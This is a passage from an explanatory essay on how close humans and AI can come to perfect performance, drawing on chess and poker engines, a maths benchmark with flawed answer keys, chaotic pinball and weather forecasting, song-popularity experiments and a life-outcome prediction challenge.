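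Time also matters because people play better when they can think for longer. Benjamin, who had advised IBM on Deep Blue in 1997, was a much weaker player than Caruana, then second in the world, yet he won his match because he had more time to think. (Leela searched fewer positions per move on the first day, when he won two of the three games, than it did afterwards, which may have helped him.) The same pattern appears at rook odds. In blitz, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. In slow games in Jerusalem in November 2025, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of only 2166. Kaufman estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 Elo points to the humans. The figure is approximate, because the opponents were different people and many in Jerusalem were young and probably underrated. But if extra time helps people this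 much, calculation is a large part of what limits them.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten puts the current gap between programs and the best humans at 2.4 pawns, without giving a source. He uses the figure to guess how far forecasters might be from their own ceiling. Kaufman's estimates allow a rough check. At classical time limits (an hour or more each), he thinks a player rated 2400 would break even against Leela if it started without a rook, and a player rated 2600 if it started without a knight. On his scale, the two handicaps differ by one pawn. If each further 200 points were also worth a pawn, a player rated 2800 would break even with a handicap of about two pawns, and a player rated a little above 2700 with one of 2.4. Alexander's figure is therefore plausible for slow games, although this check extrapolates from a handful of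 results.

It is much too low for blitz. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up a knight, a handicap he values at about five pawns. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with three minutes per player plus one second per move, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

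Handicap results depend on the human's mistakes as well as the program's strength. Starting without a rook almost certainly loses against a perfect opponent, so a perfect player has no reason to prefer one losing move to another. To win, a program has to look for moves that people answer badly. *Search-contempt* (2025) found that with an ordinary search method, Leela's play at queen odds improved as it examined more positions, but only up to a point. After that, its style came to resemble that of the best programs for normal chess, which are worse at handicap games. A new search method then improved the handicap programs by about 150 Elo points against people online. A gap measured in pawns can therefore grow because a program has become better at exploiting people, even if it is no closer to perfect play.

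### Draws limit the value of better play

Even a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake. Most experts believe that the starting position is a draw, in which case two perfect players would draw every game. Top programs already draw most of their games with each other. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* lists 27,000 games between Stockfish 18 and other programs, of which Stockfish drew 62% and lost 5%. In the final of a leading computer tournament in 2020, 73 of the 100 games were draws, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *TCEC Season 19*.

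Chess programs are still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which corresponds to an expected score of 56% against it. Checkers programs are closer to perfect play. In 2004, two of them played a 624-game match and drew 620 games. Three years later, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A far more intelligent checkers player could beat weaker opponents more often, but it could not beat a program that already plays perfectly.

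The best results a program can achieve in chess depend on its opponent. The game is theoretically a draw, but people make enough mistakes that a program can beat them almost every time.

### Poker, where luck decides hands and skill decides matches

Poker has both kinds of uncertainty that chess lacks. Players cannot see each other's cards and the next card is random, so nobody can win every hand. In a two-player game, the closest thing to perfect play is an equilibrium strategy, which mixes bets and bluffs in proportions that no opponent can beat on average.

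Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University described the poker program Libratus in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2017). Libratus first played against itself in a simplified version of the game that grouped similar hands and bet sizes. It gradually shifted towards choices that would have earned more than the ones it had made, which gave it a rough strategy for the whole game. During a match, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand, and overnight it filled gaps in the original strategy that its opponents' bets had exposed.

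In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have, against four leading professionals. To cancel some of the luck, the organizers dealt the cards in mirrored pairs, so that one professional received the cards that Libratus held against another. Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet, here worth $100 in chips). The standard error was about 0.039, so chance alone would very rarely produce a lead this large.

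If the hands were independent, that standard error implies a standard deviation of about 13.5 big blinds per hand, roughly 90 times the average gain. With that average gain, Libratus would have been ahead only about 63% of the time after 1,000 hands, so a spectator who watched for a day might have seen no sign that it was the better player. Over the whole match, its small average gain added up to about $1.8 million in chips.

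The evidence for its successor, Pluribus, is weaker. Brown and Sandholm built it for six-player games, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. Like Libratus, Pluribus learned a rough strategy by playing against itself. During a hand, it looked a few moves ahead and allowed for opponents switching between several ways of playing. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports that, after a statistical correction for some of the luck, Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, with a standard error of 0.025. The gain is slightly less than two standard errors, so it is fairly good evidence that Pluribus was better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. In a second test, five copies of Pluribus played one professional at a time, and Pluribus won 0.032 big blinds per hand with a standard error of 0.015.

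Later work has made the methods more general. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBeL, which used less poker-specific knowledge than earlier programs. It beat Dong Kim, one of Libratus's opponents, by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 0.069. In *Student of Games* (2023), Martin Schmid and colleagues applied a single learning method to chess, Go, poker and a board game about finding a hidden fugitive.

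People can measure the distance to perfect play even in a game of chance. *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, presents a strategy for a simpler form of two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. A perfect opponent could beat this strategy by less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. A player using it would still lose many hands, but almost none of those losses would be reducible.

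Candy Land is at the other extreme. In this children's board game, players draw cards that tell them where to move, and they make no choices. A superintelligence would win exactly as often as a four-year-old with the same place in the turn order. If it could see the order of the deck, it could predict the winner with certainty but couldn't change the result.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a study of how little prediction markets improve on simple models, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He agrees that forecasting is close to its ceiling and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at it. But he thinks AI will eventually be wildly superhuman at most other things, and he compares citing forecasting against this to dismissing superintelligence because AI cannot beat people at Candy Land. The comparison exaggerates, since forecasters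 differ in skill and Candy Land players do not. Still, he is right that a task on which no one could do much better is a poor test of how capable AI will become at tasks that leave more room for improvement.

### Mathematics and faulty answer keys

In mathematics, as in chess, logic determines the answer to a well-posed problem. FrontierMath, from the research organization Epoch AI, is a set of difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) puts the best score at about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

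The two scores are not quite comparable because Epoch corrected the test between them. The correction reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43 and, across all tiers, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI (June 2026), *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But removing or repairing bad problems alone could not explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

Errors like these limit scores for reasons unrelated to chance or the difficulty of mathematics. If the answer key to a 50-problem test is wrong on four problems, a perfect mathematician scores 92%. A program could score 96% only by giving at least two wrong answers that matched the key. A flaw in a problem doesn't always make its answer wrong, so the 42% figure doesn't mean the highest possible score was 58%.

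This ceiling is easy to overlook while scores are low. A few wrong answers in the key barely affect the score of a program that solves 5% of the problems, but they can account for most of the remaining errors of a program that solves 90%. If scores leveled off there, someone might mistake the limit of the test for the limit of AI's ability. Unlike the randomness of a coin toss, this error goes away when someone checks the answer key more carefully.

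### What raises the ceiling and what helps AI reach it

Chess has the highest possible ceiling on performance because its rules involve no chance and both players see the whole board, so neither luck nor missing information can cause a loss. Noughts and crosses has the same two properties, but any attentive adult plays it perfectly, so AI has no room to do better. AI had room to pull ahead in chess because perfect play requires far more calculation than a person can do. The same is true of poker, although hidden cards and luck lower its ceiling.

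Fast feedback and deep search help AI get closer to perfect play, but they don't change the result that perfect play would produce from any position. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one almost immediately. Stockfish's developers trained its latest network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, and on the best hardware version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. If each game took a year and computers were slow, people would be just as far from perfect play, but AI might never have overtaken them.

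Some readers of a draft of Alexander's essay objected that chess suits AI unusually well because of self-play. He agreed but said he was using chess only to ask how close the best people come to perfect play, which does not depend on how easily AI learns. This answers their objection, but it does not show that people are equally far from the best possible performance in forecasting, where outcomes involve chance and governments keep secrets.

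World events also provide feedback slowly, since nobody can replay an election a million times to see which forecasts were best. If AI systems fail to pull ahead of good human forecasters, the reason could be that irreducible error leaves little room to improve, or that a shortage of feedback keeps both well below the accuracy they could reach.

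## Chaotic systems, where small errors limit how far ahead anyone can see

Predicting a physical system requires measuring its present state, and every measurement is slightly wrong. Often the error grows slowly, so an astronomer who misjudges a planet's position by a kilometre today will be wrong by only a few kilometres next month. But in a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so forecasts soon become unreliable even if the forecaster knows the laws of motion perfectly.

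Let δ be the error in the initial measurement. After a time t it has grown to

error = δe^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth, known as the Lyapunov exponent. If Δ is the error that makes a forecast useless, setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run average. The forecaster cannot change λ, the rate at which errors grow, because it is a property of the system. She can reduce the initial error δ with better instruments, but T grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. If errors double every day, halving δ extends the horizon by one day. Extending it by ten days requires measurements about a thousand times as precise, and extending it by twenty requires measurements about a million times as precise. A better model or a faster computer helps only by removing errors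 that the forecaster introduces, such as rounding and mistaken equations.

A forecast can also stop being useful before T if its users need more than a slight improvement on the average. Xu and colleagues imagine farmers who need weather forecasts to be 80% accurate. If accuracy stays that high for only ten days, spending heavily on monthly forecasts would not help them.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

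*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, analyzes a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 cm. The task is to predict which disks the ball will hit.

Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the disk at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart, which is five times the original distance. After N bounces the error is therefore at least

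5^N × d

An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk in the middle, the other misses it altogether. The same formula gives the horizon for less precise measurements:

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| 0.0001 mm | 7.6 |
| 0.000001 mm | 10.4 |
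| 0.0000001 mm (an atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring 100 times more precisely adds fewer than three bounces, wherever one starts. These figures are also optimistic, since they use the slowest possible growth and assume that the forecaster knows the ball's velocity exactly. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might do better than people at predicting eight bounces ahead, with sharper cameras or a more precisely machined table, but it would reach the limit soon afterwards. (Professional players mostly avoid this part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up ramps, where its path is predictable.)

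Heninger argues that 12 bounces is the limit even in principle, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity uncertain if its position is fixed more precisely than an atom's width. This overstates the quantum effect for such a heavy object. The uncertainty principle would allow an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second to start with an error of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. In practice, the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would cause much larger errors. But even a ten-millionfold improvement in precision would only extend the limit from 12 bounces to about 22, so Heninger's broader conclusion still holds.

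### From pinball to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. Heninger and Johnson trace the assumption partly to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that an intelligence knowing every force and the position of every object could foresee the whole future. They reply that chaos magnifies any uncertainty about the present, and that some uncertainty always remains because instruments have finite precision, outside forces affect the system, and heat and quantum effects disturb matter at small scales.

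They conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. A superintelligence could still find patterns that people have missed, and often predict a system's statistics. For example, anyone in London can predict that July will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular afternoon next July. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

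The argument is much less certain for people than for pinballs. Heninger and Johnson point out that single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether it amplifies atomic-scale disturbances enough to affect what people do.

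A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* conflates two questions, since an AI can fall far short of omniscience and still be far more capable than people. The commenter's example is an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. It could not predict the weather a year ahead, but it would greatly exceed humanity at most other things. Heninger and Johnson partly agree, writing that there are "undoubtedly many tasks where there is still ample headroom above humans".

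The pinball example shows why the objection is sound. A person who judges the ball's position by eye to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces, while a machine that measured it with atomic precision could predict nearly twelve. Chaos limits both, but the person is far from the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are close to the ceiling in forecasting world events therefore needs evidence of how close people are, as well as evidence that a ceiling exists.

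### How far ahead weather forecasts can see

Researchers use twin experiments to estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted. They run a weather model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how long the two runs take to differ as much as the weather on two unrelated days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to work by Charney and colleagues in 1966. Errors in their early model doubled every five days, which implied a limit of about two weeks.

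Edward Lorenz reached a similar figure in 1969 by a different argument, summarized in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026). He used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that T has an upper limit in the atmosphere, whereas the horizon formula allows any T if δ is small enough. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so an error in a small eddy spreads quickly to larger ones and then more slowly to whole weather systems.

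If an error takes a week to spread from large storms to the whole globe, half a week to reach large storms from weather half their size, a quarter of a week for the step before that, and so on, then even the smallest initial error spreads to the whole globe within 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days. In the formula, λ rises as δ shrinks, and the faster growth cancels the benefit of measuring better. Selz and Craig use the term "butterfly effect" only for this absolute limit, not for ordinary sensitivity to initial errors.

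Lorenz's model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, as he later acknowledged. More realistic models also show a limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, but a somewhat longer one. Tiny errors grow fastest where moist air is rising and forming clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours two runs that began almost identically have entirely different clouds. The differences then spread outwards and eventually alter weather patterns across the planet. Vonich and Hakim report a 2019 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that reducing the initial errors of current forecasts to a tenth would extend skillful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Twin experiments with models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds put the limit at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

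Current forecasts fall well short of these limits. Forecasters often measure skill by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal for the time of year, usually in air pressure patterns about 5.5 km above the ground. They generally consider a forecast useful in practice only while that correlation stays above 0.6. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangu-Weather, one of the leading AI models, stays above that level for 9.3 days. Heninger and Johnson likewise write that simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. The ten-day limit is too strict for the average of many forecasts, which can retain some skill for up to 23 days because much of the random error cancels.

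Better measurement could still extend weather forecasts from ten days to fifteen. Today's forecasts start with errors large enough to affect whole weather systems, so those errors grow mostly in the slower, ordinary way. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would take over only once initial errors fell to about 10% of their current size.

### What AI weather models have gained

Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of motion in short time steps. AI models instead use a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a short time later, typically 6 to 24 hours. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as its next input.

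By 2026 several AI models had overtaken the best physics-based ones on standard measures of accuracy for forecasts up to ten days ahead, according to studies cited in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). The improvement can be small. Pangu-Weather, for example, was only slightly more accurate than the leading model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. But AI models need far less computing. In one comparison, Pangu-Weather produced a set of five three-day forecasts in 16 hours on a single processor core. A physics-based model with a similar grid needed 2,900 core hours, and a version detailed enough to simulate storm clouds needed 1.3 million.

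The horizon formula may explain why the gain in accuracy was limited. AI models usually start from the same estimates of the atmosphere as physics-based models, so δ is the same, and they can do better only by adding less error of their own. They also have weaknesses that average scores can hide. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list a failure to forecast extremes more severe than any in the training data, and Chen and colleagues note that many earlier AI models produced overly smooth forecasts that underestimated strong winds and heavy rain.

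The success of these models is nonetheless a reason to be cautious about confident claims of a limit on performance. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast weather well from past data alone, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate was based on finding a past day that closely resembled today and expecting the weather to develop in the same way. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, including from similar weather in other parts of the world, and 40 years of data was enough.

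### Searching for a better starting point with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, another AI model, to test whether the two-week limit is real. They started with the ERA5 estimate of the atmosphere at a given moment, ran a forecast, and compared it with what happened. They calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and ran the forecast again. After doing this many times, they extended the forecast by a few days and repeated the process.

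They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The adjustments reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they tuned the forecasts against 32 days of weather. The correlation then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is trying to reproduce. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting states exist, and say that finding them in advance remains an open problem. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent individual storm clouds. They argue that if errors at that scale scrambled the world's weather within two weeks, no forecast on such a grid should be able to follow the real atmosphere for a month, whatever its starting state. They suggest that small-scale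 errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

Some of the evidence supports them. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which weather-balloon data suggest ERA5 underestimates. Forecasts tuned on only the first 14 days also remained better than the originals until about day 30. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tuning had already brought the model close to the real weather of day 14, and an ordinary forecast started from a good estimate then would also stay useful for more than a week.

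The main difficulty is that the tuning can compensate for events nobody could have foreseen. Someone who has recorded 20 bounces of a pinball could adjust the starting point of a simulated ball until its path matched the recording, but this would not help her predict the next game. The adjusted starting states may also compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which explains some of the difference.

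In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) also tried adjusting the model instead of the starting state to fit each stretch of weather. Over ten days, adjusting the starting state reduced the error by 79%, adjusting the model reduced it by 76%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. A good fit is therefore not enough to tell whether the original error was in the measurement or in the model.

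Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved forecasts in both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's improvement from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the original gain evidently came from correcting faults peculiar to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say that their results make it less certain that the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit. The adjusted states might still help find errors in records of past weather.

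### Whether AI models reproduce the butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be unsuitable for measuring the limit because errors grow differently in AI models than in physics-based ones. Selz and Craig ran twin experiments with Pangu-Weather and the physics-based model ICON in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). When the initial differences between runs were as large as today's measurement errors, the two models mostly agreed. When the differences were a thousand times smaller, ICON's runs separated very quickly at first, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but Pangu-Weather's still separated at the usual slow rate. After three days, Pangu-Weather underestimated the variance between runs by a factor of about 100,000.

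A scientist who had only Pangu-Weather would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. Selz and Craig's 2026 study found that none of six AI models, including GraphCast, reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Errors grew quickly in some of them, but numerical noise in the calculations caused this growth, and in some cases it disappeared on a different type of processor. Chen and colleagues tested four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts and found that they also reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. A version of NeuralGCM failed most clearly. In the other three, small-scale differences were already near their maximum at the first step, so the test could show little about how those differences grow.

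Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the missing butterfly effect and the accurate forecasts have the same cause. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network learns their average effect on large-scale weather but not how quickly those motions amplify errors. To test this, they trained 12 networks of the same design on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Training on the full data reproduced something like the butterfly effect but made forecasts about seven times worse.

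Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its developers trained separate versions to predict 24 hours and 1 hour ahead. When run repeatedly, the 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version gives useful forecasts for only 2 days, though its errors grow much more like ICON's. This comparison is less clean because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often, which gives it more chances to add its own errors. It also generated more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

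These experiments show that current AI models cannot reliably measure how tiny errors grow, but they do not prove that the two-week limit is correct. Selz and Craig compared AI models with ICON, but nobody can run the real atmosphere twice to check ICON. Their most detailed simulation covered only three days of weather from a single starting date. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that an AI model that disagrees with a physics-based one is not necessarily wrong.

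The disagreement makes little difference to forecasters for now, since both kinds of model predict that better measurements will help. Their predictions would diverge once initial errors fell to about a tenth of today's size. Each further improvement in measurement would then extend forecasts very little if the physics-based models are right, but by about as much as before if the AI models are right.

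## Social outcomes and individual lives

In 2004 and 2005, researchers at Columbia University offered the same 48 songs in several separate online markets to see whether the same songs would become hits in each. Their experiment, Music Lab, showed how people who copy one another amplify early accidents, which makes the success of a song, a book or a post hard to predict. Individual lives are hard to predict partly because they can depend on events that no dataset records.

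### How copying amplifies accidents

Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each. Every new listener downloads one of them, and the chance of choosing a song equals its share of the downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to choose either. If she chooses song A, the next listener has a two-thirds chance of choosing A, and if he does, the one after him has a three-quarters chance of choosing it.

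In this process, known as Pólya's urn, song A's share eventually stabilizes, but it is equally likely to end up anywhere from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If 700 listeners ignored each other and chose at random, the standard deviation would be about 2 points.

Even someone who knows everything about the two songs can't predict the winner before the downloads start, but prediction gets easier as downloads accumulate. Once A has 60 downloads and B has 40, A's final share will probably be within 10 points of 60%. Early accidents matter most here and later ones hardly matter, unlike in a weather forecast, where small errors keep growing.

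### The same songs in parallel worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States, for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Participants picked songs by unknown bands from a menu, listened to them, rated them, and could then download them for free.

The website randomly assigned each person to one of nine "worlds". In one, people saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured each song's appeal when nobody could copy other people's choices. In the other eight, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and drew on the same pool of people, so differences between the eight worlds could only come from chance and from copying that amplified it.

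The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different participants. In the second run, they made popularity more noticeable by listing the most downloaded songs first. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the figures below for the eight worlds with download counts. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if all songs have equal downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all.

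| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Order of songs on the menu | random | most downloaded first |
| Chance of listening to the current top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

Success also varied from world to world. Salganik and colleagues found that the most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. It was larger in the worlds with download counts than between two random halves of the world without them. It was also about 50% larger in the second run than in the first, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the increase may have come from people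 starting at the top of the list rather than wanting to follow the crowd.

Salganik and colleagues concluded that there are inherent limits to predicting hits, however much skill or information a forecaster has. This is true for a forecaster who knows the songs and the audience's general tastes. Someone who also knew what each visitor liked and the order in which they would arrive could do better, but no record company could obtain that information.

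Average results were much easier to predict. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the correlation between the two runs was 0.93. The songs clearly differed in appeal, and much of the uncertainty was about how they would fare in any one world. A real record company can release an album in only one world. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on a newcomer's first album, which sold 378 copies in three months. Music executives may also misjudge what people like, so failures like this don't prove that they forecast as well as anyone could. To distinguish misjudgment from unpredictability, one would have to compare the executives' forecasts with the songs' appeal to listeners who can't see each other's choices.

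### Whether quality wins in the end

When listeners copy one another, an inferior song can stay on top if the crowd's influence outweighs the difference in quality. Otherwise, the better song should gradually catch up. Salganik and Watts tested this in an experiment with 12,207 participants by showing people false download counts that reversed the real order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

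*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) makes a stronger case for recovery. It reanalysed earlier experiments in which people had initially seen information that heavily favoured the worse option, and found that the better option became more popular over time in each. In a new, longer experiment, the better option eventually became dominant in every trial. Some of the unpredictability that Music Lab measured may therefore be temporary, though downloads there had mostly settled by the end. People may also move on to new songs or news stories before the better ones have time to catch up.

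The way a market ranks its products can also affect how predictable its outcomes are. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, asked 1,621 people to choose from ten science stories and recommend the one they read if they found it interesting. The website listed the most recommended stories first in some worlds and ranked stories by quality in others. The researchers estimated quality as the share of readers who recommended a story after opening it. Participants saw recommendation counts under both rankings, but results varied significantly less between worlds under the quality ranking.

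Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that copying need not make a market unpredictable. One weakness in their evidence is that they pooled data from all the worlds to estimate quality, so every world with a quality ranking showed the stories in the same order at any given moment. That shared order would have made the worlds' results more alike even if it had been wrong. Still, the experiment shows that the error floor for a social outcome can depend on rules that people chose and could change, such as how a website ranks stories.

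### Predicting which posts will spread

Researchers who study markets and lives often report R², which compares a model's squared error with that of someone who always predicts the average:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of predicting the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average outcome. It compares a forecast's mean squared error with the variance of the outcomes, so the highest attainable R² is 1 minus the irreducible error divided by that variance.

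Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times people would share links posted on Twitter. They had 852 million posts by 51 million users from February 2015. They trained a model on the first three weeks and tested it on the last week, using only information available before each post appeared. Waiting for the first few shares makes prediction much easier, as it does with Pólya's urn, but doesn't help anyone write a successful post.

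Predictions based on facts about the content alone had an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2, and adding the average success of the user's previous posts raised it to 0.42. The best result was 0.48, for a subset of posts with complete information. The user's past success alone predicted success almost as well as all the facts combined.

Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is random. The result is suggestive, but their measures of content were crude. They covered a link's website, its subject and the words in its title, but not whether the post was funny or the news surprising. A program that could judge these things might have learned more from the content.

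They also estimated what a perfect forecaster could achieve, using a simulated network of 7 million users. When someone shared a post, each person connected to them had a fixed chance of sharing it too, which depended on how infectious the post was. For each of thousands of starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, they ran 1,000 simulations and measured how much the results varied. A forecaster who knew both the starting user and the post's infectiousness could reach an R² of 0.93 if all posts were equally infectious, but only 0.60 if infectiousness varied by 15% between posts. The drop is probably because the most infectious posts have larger and more variable results.

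Imperfect knowledge lowered R² further. In one simulation, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%. Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is probably close to what they achieved. The simulation shows that chance could limit even a perfect forecaster to an R² of 0.60, but it does not show that this happens on Twitter. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model might give different figures, and that a few very large outcomes can strongly affect R².

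### Thousands of facts about each child

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone could predict outcomes in individual lives. It used a study of thousands of families who had a child around 2000 in 20 large American cities. Researchers had interviewed parents, children and teachers repeatedly until the child was nine. Salganik and his colleagues invited others to use these answers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers tested predictions from 160 teams on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

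Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, report that the teams had 12,942 facts about each child, but the best R² for grades was only 0.19. This means the typical error was just 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child. Predictions of the other five outcomes were also poor, and the best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression.

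Three of the six outcomes were yes-or-no events. In the training data, layoffs and participation in job training each occurred in 21% to 23% of families, but eviction occurred in only 6%. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) warns that these differences make the R² values hard to compare. Forecasts of a rare event can also be useful even when R² is low. If half of all families had a 2% chance of eviction and the other half a 10% chance, a perfect forecaster who knew each family's risk would have an R² of only about 0.03. A charity with enough money to help half the families would still do far more good by choosing the half with five times the risk.

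Although the many teams used different methods, they all learned from the same small sample, which for grades contained only 2,121 children. Their failure to do better therefore doesn't show that the outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if each of the 12,942 facts had just two possible values, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts and allowed each pair to interact, a program would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers.

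The teams' prediction errors may therefore have been well above the floor even for the facts they had. Their agreement indicates a limit on what people could learn from data on those children with the methods of the time. At most, it bounds the information in that survey, and it is little evidence of what a different or larger survey could reveal.

### What the families said

To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far better or far worse than the Challenge's most accurate program had predicted. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards a convenient explanation.

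Some explanations for the prediction errors involved events after the last survey, which took place when the children were nine. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a stable early childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually left school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His average grade that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the program had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs again.

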